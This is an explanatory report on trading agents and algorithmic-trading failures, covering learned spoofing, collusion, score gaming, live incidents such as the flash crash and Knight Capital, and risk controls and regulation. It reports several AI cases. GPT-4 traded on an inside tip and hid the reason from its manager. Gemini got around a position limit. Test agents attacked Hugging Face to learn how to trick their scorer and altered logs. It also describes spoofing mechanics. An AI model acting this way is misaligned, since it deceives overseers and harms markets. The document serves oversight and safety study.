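If agents punish cheating, no single owner gains by making an agent compete harder, so the remedy has to come from outside. A regulator could delay or blur the information that lets agents detect cheating, but this could easily backfire in a noisy market. Dou and colleagues found that more noise weakens punishment but strengthens the learning bias, so blurring prices to break up a cartel might only replace one cause of high profits with the other. More competitors should help with both causes.

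An owner can repair a learning bias and has a financial reason to. In the example above, a trader whose rival holds back earns 126.6 instead of 112.5 by trading harder, and the rival's profit falls by a quarter. The agent needs more exploration, a longer memory, or updates for the orders it didn't place, but its reward can stay the same. The owner of the agent that still holds back would see its score drop for no visible reason, because part of that score had depended on a rival making the same mistake.

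Competition will correct the fault only if the agents don't all share it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can cope with individually naive traders as long as their errors are independent, but that agents with similar training data or the same underlying model may make the same errors. Thousands of retail agents that run on two or three companies' models could well do so, though the experiments above did not test that case.

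### The same bias in a run on a fund

A similar bias can hurt the agents themselves. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation for the European Central Bank in which AI investors decided whether to stay in a mutual fund or withdraw their money. As in a bank run, each investor has reason to leave if the fund's assets are weak or if many others are leaving.

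The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund's assets were strong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after a cat that sits on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. An investor that suffers a large loss learns to withdraw, and then gets no data from the periods when staying would have been profitable.

Investors based on language models never withdrew when the fund was strong. In the middle range, where the right choice depends on what others do, they disagreed with one another and were hard to predict. So the choice of learning method may matter as much to a fund's stability as the condition of its assets. However, this result comes from a simplified game in which investors can only stay or leave.

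### Learning to spoof

Spoofing is placing orders one intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. It is illegal in the United States, and people have made money from it in real markets. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to model what encourages traders to spoof. In 2020, Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful strategies, to search for profitable ways to trade in an artificial market. The algorithm arrived at market manipulation, although nobody had intended it to.

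Byrd ran the clearest experiment on what causes this problem and how to prevent it. The simulated market contained 1,000 ordinary traders, ten fast traders that predicted prices from the balance of orders waiting to buy and sell, and one Q-learning agent. The agent's reward was its profit or loss in dollars whenever it closed a position, minus a small cost for every message to the exchange. It could take five actions, each of them legal: buy at once, offer to buy slightly below the market price, cancel its offers, sell, or do nothing.

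The profitable sequence was to buy shares, place large buy orders just below the market price, wait for the fast traders to mistake these for real demand and bid the price up, then sell the shares and cancel the orders. Byrd had written a program that did this deliberately and used its records to train a detector, a neural network that scores an agent's last 20 actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing).

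| Agent | Detector reading | Average daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rule | 0.000 | $517 |
| Fixed spoofing rule | 0.842 | $48,627 |
| Learner that can't place or cancel waiting orders | 0.000 | $405 |
| Learner with all actions | 0.755 | $61,764 |
| Learner with detector in the reward | 0.072 | $19,987 |
| Learner with detector filtering its actions | 0.043 | $21,871 |

The learner that could take every action started to spoof, although its reward had no term for spoofing. With smaller fake orders, it made up to $121,000 a day. It also had rare but disastrous days, probably when someone accepted one of its fake offers.

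Removing the ability to place and cancel waiting orders stopped the behaviour completely. It also prevented most honest uses of such orders, which a market maker, for instance, could not work without.

The other two remedies left all actions available to the agent. The first multiplied the reward from each profitable sale by 1 minus the detector's reading, so a $1,000 profit with a reading of 0.9 was worth $100. Byrd left losses at full size, which avoids the loophole that Trade-R1's designers found when they multiplied losses as well. The second multiplied each action's estimated value by the same factor when the agent chose what to do, to make suspicious actions less likely. As printed, this formula has the loophole, because shrinking a negative value towards zero makes the agent more likely to choose that action. That would matter little if the actions the agent was likely to choose all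 had positive values.

Both remedies cut the detector's reading by at least 90%, and Byrd concludes that the agents traded profitably without learning to spoof. That conclusion calls for some caution, because these agents still earned about 40 times as much as the honest rule, and nine of the ten fast traders still lost over $80,000 a day each on average, compared with less than $2,000 when the agent was honest. The extra actions may allow much better honest trading, or the agents may have found a milder way to fool the same traders, which the detector, trained on one hand-written spoofer, did not recognise. The detector looked only at the type and direction of each order, and Byrd used it both to train the agents and to judge them. He acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour the detector recognises.

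An agent can learn to manipulate the order book even if it isn't trying to profit from price moves. In 2023, Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas studied a market maker, which profits from the gap between buying and selling prices and tries not to build up too much inventory. They found that a learning algorithm in this role would manipulate the order book more often when the penalty for holding inventory was weaker. A stronger penalty should therefore reduce manipulation, though its usual purpose is to limit risk. They also concluded from Nasdaq data that conditions there were suitable for an algorithm to learn this behaviour.

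A trading agent can also move the market through what it posts online. In 2025, David Byrd published a simulation in which a reinforcement-learning agent traded and also controlled a language model that posted to a social feed other traders read. The agent learned to increase its profit by adjusting how positive or negative the posts were. A spoofing detector that checks only orders would miss this. The simplest safeguard is not to give a trading agent an account it can post from.

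Intent is a legal difficulty in all these cases. US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before anyone accepts it, and Byrd notes that the regulator's guidance excludes merely reckless trading. An owner who asked only for profit may have had no such intent, and it is unclear what intent would mean for a table of estimated values.

### Trading on an inside tip

An agent can also break the law without being trained on profit, if its instructions put enough weight on results. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated portfolio at an invented company. A manager told GPT-4 that the company was in trouble and needed better results, and GPT-4's search for good trades went badly. Then a colleague gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management did not approve of insider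 trading.

The agent used the tip to buy the shares in roughly three-quarters of the runs. In about nine out of ten of those cases, it hid the real reason when it reported to its manager, and it usually kept hiding it when the manager asked directly. It used the tip much less often when the researchers removed the pressure.

The pressure here came from a score given to the agent as text, one of the three routes described earlier. A customer who writes that the agent must make 10% this month or lose the account recreates part of the experiment. The concealment also matters to anyone who relies on an agent's explanations, because GPT-4 often gave the real reason in its private notes and a different one in its report. Gemini did much the same when it got around the limit on holding in Alpha Arena's tests.

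These rates describe a 2023 model in a scenario designed to elicit misconduct. Apollo's researchers later used the same scenario with Llama 3.3 70B, a newer open model, which also traded on the tip and concealed doing so often enough for them to test a lie detector. The behaviour was therefore not unique to GPT-4, but these results do not show how often the models that brokers now offer would do the same. The scenario is also now well known, and a model that recognises it as a test may behave better than it would with a real account.

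### What a simulated market leaves out

A simulation can show that a reward is enough to produce a behaviour under stated conditions, but not how often that behaviour occurs in real markets. Some of the conditions simulated here are far from realistic.

The most obvious obstacle is the time the programs need to learn. Dou and colleagues' programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle down. At one trade per second during US market hours, that is between three years and about 8,500 years, in a market whose rules never change. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulators. Firms do, but a firm's simulator doesn't contain its rivals' actual programs. Programs trained separately by two firms might not learn to restrain each other, or might learn signals that the other doesn't recognise. A shared learning bias avoids this problem because each program can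 acquire it alone.

The fast traders in Byrd's market also never changed their trading rule. While the unrestricted agent was spoofing, nine of the ten lost an average of $757,000 a day each, nearly all of it to the ordinary traders. Real firms would change their models, stop trading or complain to the exchange, and the exchange would know which account had placed the orders. The agent's profit of $61,764 a day therefore doesn't show what spoofing would earn in practice.

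Tran and Yu trained small models for about 100,000 periods and warn that larger models, longer memories or open negotiation might produce collusion that their tests did not. Their method also requires an exact copy of the market, including every trader in it. Nobody can make such a copy of Nasdaq, so it is much harder to prove that a live agent's rivals would punish it than to observe that profits are high.

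## Trading failures in live markets and what caused them

Automated trading has also gone wrong with real money, and in a few cases regulators or courts have published enough to show why. Most of the programs involved were much simpler than the learning agents in those simulations.

### The sell algorithm of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff of the two main US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied the trade-by-trade records for that day and the three before it.

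At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Greece's debts, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500. The regulators' report did not name the seller, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program with a target of selling 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

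The rule treats volume as a proxy for how much selling the market can absorb. That is reasonable on most days, but here the program's own sales helped to raise the volume:

1. The program sold contracts, and high-frequency traders bought many of them.
2. These firms avoid holding large positions, so they soon sold the contracts on, often to one another.
3. Every resale counted as volume.
4. The program measured the higher volume and sold faster.

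The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) reports that the high-frequency traders switched to heavy selling after about ten minutes, and that the program sped up in response.

A simple calculation shows how strong this loop can be. Suppose other people trade V contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells adds m contracts to the next minute's volume, counting the original sale. The program's sales then settle at

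0.09V / (1 − 0.09m)

contracts a minute. If V is 5,000, that is about 500 when nobody resells (m = 1), 820 when each contract changes hands five times and 4,500 when it changes hands ten times. Above about 11 the sales never settle, and the program sells faster every minute until it has finished.

By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or 2,600 a minute. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. After the pause, the price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

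The damage had already spread to individual shares. In more than 300 securities, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Many of the orders behind these trades came from retail customers. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

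According to the regulators' report, the sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same company took more than five hours because the company also considered price and time.

How much of the crash the program caused is still disputed. It sold more contracts during the recovery than during the fall, so its selling alone can't have pushed prices down. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that market makers could not take on enough inventory to absorb a large, sudden imbalance. They conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, partly by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders doubted the official explanation altogether. In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing the same futures market, including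 on the day of the crash, and he later pleaded guilty.

Even so, this is the clearest public case of a bad target. The program followed its instructions and would have scored very well if judged by how closely it kept to 9%. But it didn't learn, and its trading performance wasn't used to adjust it. The only problem it shares with an agent steered by a score is that the number it followed became a worse guide once the program acted on it.

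### Knight Capital's old code

In late July 2012, Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, made a mistake while installing new software. The faulty trading that followed on 1 August cost it over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

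The program at fault, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It made no forecasts and had no reward. The SEC traces the failure back nine years:

- **2003.** Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
- **2005.** Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled an order. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
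- **July 2012.** A technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check. The new code also reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.
- **1 August 2012.** Orders carrying that flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. In roughly 45 minutes, Knight bought $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Its eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%.

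Knight had several chances to avoid or limit the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the program that sent the orders wasn't connected to that limit. Knight's unwanted positions came to over 3,000 times that amount. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those too.

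No score was to blame. SMARS needed a running count of the shares already traded but didn't have one, whereas the flash-crash program followed a number it should have ignored. Knight automatically shut down some strategies elsewhere in the firm when their losses passed a limit, and a similar limit might have helped here. A few minutes of P&L are almost no evidence of skill, but a program losing $10 million a minute should be stopped without waiting for a statistical test.

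The SEC also criticises Knight's response to an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of its desks kept generating quotes from test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a checklist item, but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Developers who add a penalty to an agent's reward after each bad episode could similarly overlook failures that have not yet occurred.

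### The supercomputer and the tycoon

K1, an AI trading system in a London court case, had good scores to begin with. *AI-powered investments*, an account of *Tyndaris v VWM* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes a 2017 agreement under which Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, would run an account for VWM using K1. VWM, the investment company of the property tycoon Samathur Li Kin-kan, wanted trading without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias.

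Raffaele Costa of Tyndaris showed Li simulations in which K1 made double-digit returns, according to OER Live's *Artificial Intelligence*. Li let it manage $2.5 billion, $250 million of it his own cash and the rest borrowed from Citigroup. K1 began trading in late 2017 and by February 2018 was regularly losing money.

K1's worst documented day was 14 February. According to Bloomberg's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune*, it bought $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures that morning, expecting the index to rise. US inflation figures were higher than expected, the index fell, and K1's stop-loss closed the position at a loss of 1.4%, or $20.5 million, which was about 8% of Li's own cash. The index recovered within hours.

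Tyndaris sued for $3 million in unpaid fees, and Li's company countersued for $23 million, according to Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund*. Li's side alleged that Costa had exaggerated what K1 could do. Li's lawyers argued that a system as sophisticated as Costa had described would not have triggered the stop-loss that day. They also alleged that Costa had overstated the developers' credentials by linking them to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Li and Costa also disputed how thorough the backtesting had been. No judgment on these allegations appears to have been published.

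The trading results are also inconclusive. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from two months of live trading has a standard error of about 2.4, so a good system could easily have lost money over that period. The rebound on 14 February is weak evidence too, because a stop-loss would have to predict recoveries to avoid ever closing a position before one.

Tyndaris may have chosen K1's 1.4% threshold using simulations of calm markets, though press accounts of the dispute don't explain how it was set. If the S&P 500 has an annual volatility of 10% and no trend, it falls 1.4% below its starting point at some point during about one trading day in 40. At a volatility of 20%, that happens on about one day in four. US shares had been unusually calm in 2017 and became much more volatile in early February 2018, so a threshold that looked safe in simulations of calm markets would have closed many positions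 because of ordinary price movements.

In this case a simulated score may have misled the investor, but it isn't known to have changed K1's behaviour. The public accounts don't include the number of versions tested or the data used, both of which are needed to judge whether K1 was overfitted.

### Copied forecasts at Two Sigma

US authorities allege that a score led to unwanted trades at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades largely by computer model. They say a person, rather than a trading agent, gamed the score.

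The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu, who built forecasting models at Two Sigma, secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they effectively copied the forecasts of the firm's other models. It also alleges that he told the firm their forecasts were unique. The firm then bought and sold securities in amounts it had not intended. This cost some clients at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid.

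Copying a good model is profitable for the copier because a firm with hundreds of models values a new one by what it adds to the rest. According to Investment Executive, the alleged aim was to create a false impression that Wu's models were generating unique alpha.

Suppose a firm already trades on a model with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10%, and adds an equally good one.

| | Return above the risk-free rate | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
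|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model alone | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| With a second, independent model | 20% | 14% | 1.4 |
| With a copy of the first | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |

The copy has a Sharpe ratio of 1 by itself, so its record looks fine. But adding it only doubles the original bet, which the firm could have done without paying for a new model, and leaves the firm with 41% more volatility than it expected.

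Comparing the models' forecasts would reveal the copy, but a check made only before release would miss later changes. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu altered the models' parameters after the firm had approved them, and that he had tested the models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. The firm paid him about $23 million in inflated year-end compensation. When the firm discovered the scheme, he allegedly made further changes to hide the earlier ones. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in September 2025, and they describe everything in the indictment as an allegation.

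In a separate case earlier in 2025, Two Sigma itself agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties. The SEC found that employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of the models by March 2019, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. The SEC also found that the firm had failed to supervise the employee who changed more than a dozen models without authorisation. The penalties also covered a breach of whistleblower protection rules.

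An automated agent with the same access could do what Wu is accused of. If a program allocates capital to agents by their returns and one agent can read the others' orders, that agent can easily get a larger share by copying the leader. Multiplicative weights would reward the copy as much as the original. As with the closed-trades trick, an algorithm could end up copying without any intent to deceive.

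### Language-model agents that hold money

Few first-hand accounts describe LLM agents moving money in error. The best-known ones come from cryptocurrency, where anyone can see the transfers and the developers often explain publicly what happened.

In March 2025, an agent called aixbt, which posts market commentary on X and had its own wallet, sent 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000, to a stranger. The agent's maintainer said that an attacker had got into its control dashboard and queued two malicious replies. By that account, the attacker took over a channel whose instructions the agent carried out, rather than persuading the language model to send the money.

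In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde mistakenly sent a stranger on X about 5% of the entire supply of a token named after the agent, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars at the quoted price. The stranger had asked for a small donation. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had set up the agent to trade with its own wallet and had given it an ambitious profit target. He explained that the agent had lost its conversation history in a crash and had recovered its personality from its logs, but not the information about what its wallet held. Giving tokens away did nothing to meet the profit target, so the cause was the lost data rather than the target.

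Nof1 reported that several models misread the order of prices in its tests before Alpha Arena. Its early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest, but the models read them as oldest to newest, even though the prompt explained the order. A model that makes this mistake will think a rising price is falling. Its score will suffer, but no one could tell from the score alone that the layout was the reason, and an optimiser like the one in ATLAS might then rewrite a sound strategy. Nof1 solved the problem by reversing the list.

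### The causes compared

| Cause | Case | Cost | Part played by a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad target | Sell algorithm, 2010 | About $1 trillion of market value, briefly | None; the target was a share of volume |
| Software fault | Knight Capital, 2012 | Over $460 million | None |
| Software fault | Lobstar Wilde, 2026 | About 5% of a token's supply | None known |
| Human tampering (alleged) | Two Sigma, 2021–2023 | At least $165 million, repaid | Model performance affected pay |
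| Outside attack | aixbt, 2025 | About $106,000 | None |
| Disputed | Tyndaris v VWM, 2017–2018 | $23 million claimed | Simulated returns helped to win the client |

None of these cases came from a learning agent gaming its reward. The closest example outside a simulated market is Gemini's evasion of the limit on holding, which happened in testing and involved no training. The documented cases of trading agents hacking their rewards, such as the padding in Trading-R1's theses and the spoofing in Byrd's simulation, come from research.

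That is only weak evidence that live agents rarely game their reward. Most of these failures became public because prices moved visibly, a regulator investigated, a client sued or the transfer was on a public blockchain. A firm that catches an agent gaming its reward has no reason to announce it, and if the trick raises real profits, the firm may never look for it. Two Sigma employees had noticed the vulnerabilities by early 2019, but the SEC didn't publish its findings until almost six years later.

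There is also no count of how many learning agents trade real money, partly because trading firms rarely disclose how they train their agents. Zero known cases would be reassuring among 10,000 closely monitored agents but would mean very little among ten.

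## Controls that do not depend on the score

A limit on losses could have stopped Knight Capital's program before anyone worked out why it was sending orders. Other controls share this advantage because they work whether an agent's score is accurate, gamed or due to luck. Some protect the score, while others slow its effect on the agent or restrict the agent's orders. The law requires firms to use several of these controls.

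### Keeping the score out of the agent's reach

An agent should not be able to change its own score. The safest arrangement is for a separate program to compute the score from the exchange's or broker's records, on a system the agent cannot write to. An agent's own log can be wrong even by accident. Suppose a crash deletes Thursday's 2% loss from the $10,000 agent's log. The annualized Sharpe ratio for the remaining four days is 11.2, compared with 3.5 for the full week. The log also implies a closing balance of $10,403, while the broker's records show $10,195, so a program that compared the two would find the error immediately.

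The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, already requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to check their logs against the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing firms. They must do so in real time if those records arrive in real time. The check is meant to measure the firm's risk, but a trustworthy score needs the same records.

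In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found in the agents' transcripts. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They altered some logs within their reach, but the investigators saw no successful change to the original record. This single incident did not involve trading, but a trading agent with access to files and the internet could have similar opportunities.

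A false score can also do damage when the agent did not falsify it. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied optimisers, programs that rewrite a language model's instructions to raise a score, as ATLAS does. They told the optimiser to make the model more helpful but gave it a score for harmfulness instead. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 7% to 54%. When they did not falsify the score and used only harmful questions, the share fell by 2 percentage points with one score but rose by 16 to 18 points with two others that were less sensitive to safety.

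The optimiser followed the score even though the score contradicted the instructions. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once and reported the highest level over 50 rewrites. This exaggerates small effects but can hardly explain a rise of more than 40 points. With GPT-5.1, a newer model, the rise was 24 points. An optimiser like the one in ATLAS also receives a bare number, so a bug that reversed the sign of the returns could lead it to turn a good strategy into a bad one while giving a plausible diagnosis each week.

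Zhao and colleagues also left the real score unchanged and planted fake favourable feedback among the questions. This raised the share of harmful answers by 23 percentage points, but by only 7 when the program highlighted text that might not be genuine feedback. Trading agents read news and social-media posts that anyone can write, so the program should deliver the score separately from them. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing several independent scores and flagging large disagreements, though they did not test this.

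Protecting the score keeps it accurate, but it may still measure the wrong thing. If the score is profit on closed trades, an agent can raise it by leaving losing trades open, just as easily when the exchange supplies the figures. An agent that holds a thinly traded token could also push up the token's price just before the program computes the score, and the exchange's record would be genuine. Keeping the formula secret helps little, because a learning algorithm can learn to leave losing trades open without seeing the formula.

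### Slowing the response to a score

A cap on adaptation limits how far one score can move the agent. The Friday program raises the agent's limit by at most 10% a week. If someone checks the scores against the broker's records every four weeks, a run of false scores can raise the limit by up to 46% before the check, compared with 10% if the checks are weekly.

A cap on each increase in the agent's limit doesn't cap the total increase. Even at 1% a week, the limit grows by 68% in a year if every score is favourable. The owner therefore also needs an outer boundary, such as 25% above the last level that a person approved. At 10% a week, the limit reaches that boundary after three winning weeks in a row. An agent with no skill achieves this one time in eight, so reviewers should expect many of these cases to be luck.

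If the program cuts an agent's capital faster than it raises it, even a profitable agent can end up with almost none. Suppose the program adds 5% after a profitable week and removes 20% after a losing one. An agent with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 makes money in just over 55% of weeks, so after a year it would typically have about 2% of its original capital.

GRPO limits how far a trained model's word probabilities can move, but a small shift can still turn a hold into a sell. Limiting the number of edited words in a prompt has the same weakness, since Nof1 found that trivial edits changed its models' habits. Measuring the change in decisions directly is more useful. The owner can run the old and new versions on the same 200 past situations and hold the new one back if more than 10 orders differ. Language models vary from run to run, so the owner should first run the old version twice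 to see how often its own orders differ. It doesn't matter if the model has memorised the prices, because the test compares orders rather than profits. However, the test will miss a change that appears only in situations outside the 200, such as a crash.

A person can also approve changes before they take effect. RTS 6 requires someone designated by senior management to authorise every substantial update to an algorithm that leads to orders. For each material change to the software, the firm must record when it was made, what it changed, who made it and who approved it. The regulation doesn't specify whether an agent's weekly rewrite of its own instructions counts as a substantial update, and the record has to name a person even if a language model made the change.

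Approval can easily become a formality. A firm with 20 agents that each change every week would have to approve 1,040 rewrites a year, many of them supported by a convincing explanation and a profitable week. Reviewers could judge the changed decisions before seeing the score, so that a lucky week doesn't influence their judgment.

An owner who may want to return to an earlier version of an agent should save that version's notes and limits along with its instructions or model weights. The owner should also rehearse the switch, since Knight Capital made its problem worse by trying to undo its update. Even if the switch goes smoothly, the newer version's trades remain, so the old version inherits positions it might never have opened.

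All these measures delay good changes as much as bad ones. They also do nothing about an agent that was bad from the start.

### Limits on orders and losses

Limits on trading are useful even if nobody knows what has gone wrong. They belong in the program that passes on the agent's orders, or at the broker, because a language model can disobey a limit written into its prompt. Gemini got around one such rule in Alpha Arena's tests.

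| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order size | One enormous order | Thousands of small ones |
| Price band | Orders far from the current price | Bad trades at normal prices |
| Cap on repeated orders | A program stuck in a loop | Slow overtrading |
| Leverage limit | Positions too large for the account | Several agents making the same bet |
| Loss limit | Further trading after a large loss | Slow losses and sudden price jumps |
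| Kill switch | New and unfilled orders | Positions already open |
| Staged capital | A large loss from an early fault | Rare losses and problems of scale |

Knight's case shows that one kind of limit isn't enough. Its 4 million trades averaged about $1,700 each, so a maximum order size probably wouldn't have blocked them. RTS 6 also requires a cap on repeated executions, a kind of limit that could have stopped Knight's program. Once a strategy reaches the cap, the system has to disable it until a designated employee turns it back on.

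A daily loss limit can fail to stop steady, smaller losses. If an agent may lose up to 2% a day and loses 0.5% every day, it never reaches the limit, but after a year it has lost 72% of the account. A 10% limit on drawdown, the account's fall from its peak value, would stop the agent after 22 days.

A drawdown limit also stops good agents. The table shows the average time before an agent's account falls 10% from its peak, assuming a risk-free rate of zero, normally distributed returns and continuous monitoring.

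| Annual volatility | Agent with no skill | Agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 months | 29 months |
| 20% | 3 months | 5 months |

At 20% volatility, the limit stops a skilled agent almost as quickly as an unskilled one. An owner who treats every breach as proof of failure will discard many good agents. It makes more sense to pause the agent and find out what happened, and to set the limit based on the agent's normal volatility.

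RTS 6 requires a firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders, but this doesn't close positions. Suppose the Friday program has raised an agent's leverage to 2.6 times its account, and the owner switches the agent off in the evening with the position open. If the stock opens 5% lower the next morning, the account loses 13%. The regulation therefore also requires firms to plan how they will manage outstanding positions after a shutdown. Retail customers have to make their own plan, and Robinhood (2026) warns them that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Cutting off the agent's access at the broker is safer than telling the agent to stop, because it works even if the agent doesn't follow instructions.

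Another simple safeguard is to give the agent its own account. Robinhood limits an agent to the money the customer deposits in that account, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). This caps the customer's loss as long as the agent can't borrow or sell options without enough money to cover them. Robinhood's agents began by trading shares, and Finder reports that Robinhood added options soon after.

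Staged capital means starting an agent with little money and adding more in steps. Similarly, RTS 6 requires a firm to set limits on an algorithm's positions, its orders, and the number of instruments and exchanges it trades before deploying it. A firm learns little about rare losses from the early stages. The 1% strategy from earlier has a 97% chance of getting through a three-month stage without a crash. The firm also can't tell from small orders how far large ones would move the price.

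### When many agents stop together

Loss limits that close positions can worsen a market decline if many agents have them. Suppose 100 agents hold the same stock, and each sells all its shares once the price has fallen by a set percentage, which varies between agents. If bad news cuts the price by 6%, the agents whose limits are reached sell, which lowers the price further and triggers other agents' limits.

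| Price impact of each agent's sale | Total fall if limits are spread evenly from 5% to 10% | Total fall if every limit is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% |
| 0.03 percentage points | 7.5% | 9% |
| 0.05 percentage points | 11% | 11% |

In the middle row, only 50 agents sell because their limits are spread out. In the last row, spreading them out doesn't help, because every sale triggers another until all 100 agents have sold. Brokers that offer every customer the same default limit could therefore make such a fall more likely. Agents could sell in stages, or stop buying well before they have to sell. But an owner who expects the others to sell has a reason to sell first.

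RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, but a firm can plan only for its own shutdown because it can't see which other firms are about to stop. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that agents responding in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drifted from their original goals. She suggested exploring whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The speech contains no design or timetable for such controls.

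A switch that stopped only AI agents would need a reliable way to identify their orders, which is hard because a retail agent trades through its owner's account. Stopping everyone would also stop the buyers who might end a fall in prices. But prices recovered after the five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash, so even a brief halt may help.

The Bank is using simulations to study the problem. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that tests would focus on herding, in which many traders make the same move at once. The Bank rejected the committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. By June it was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to find out which features of an agent's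 design lead to herding. Breeden also said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, so the danger depends largely on how they use it in future.

Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had warned that agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price). The committee's November assessment also considered agents at different institutions that respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

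Authorities could also control agents through the financial services they depend on. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests that central banks might hold emergency controls for high-risk situations, while consumer regulators oversee the registration of wallets that agents control. An agent could avoid some of these controls by using cryptocurrency, but the post points out that authorities could still act where crypto is exchanged for ordinary money.

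### What the law requires of firms

In the United States, the most relevant rule is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced it for brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that give customers direct access. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires such a broker to have controls that:

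- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price, their size or the number of duplicates
- let only approved people and accounts use its trading systems
- send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", except for some compliance checks that it can assign to another registered broker. A customer's agent therefore can't loosen the financial limits. The broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

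These controls exist mainly to protect the broker and the market rather than the customer. According to *Market Access*, a page from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, brokers must control their risks to avoid endangering their own finances, other market participants, the integrity of trading or the stability of the financial system. An agent that loses 0.5% of its owner's money every day threatens none of these, so its orders would pass every check.

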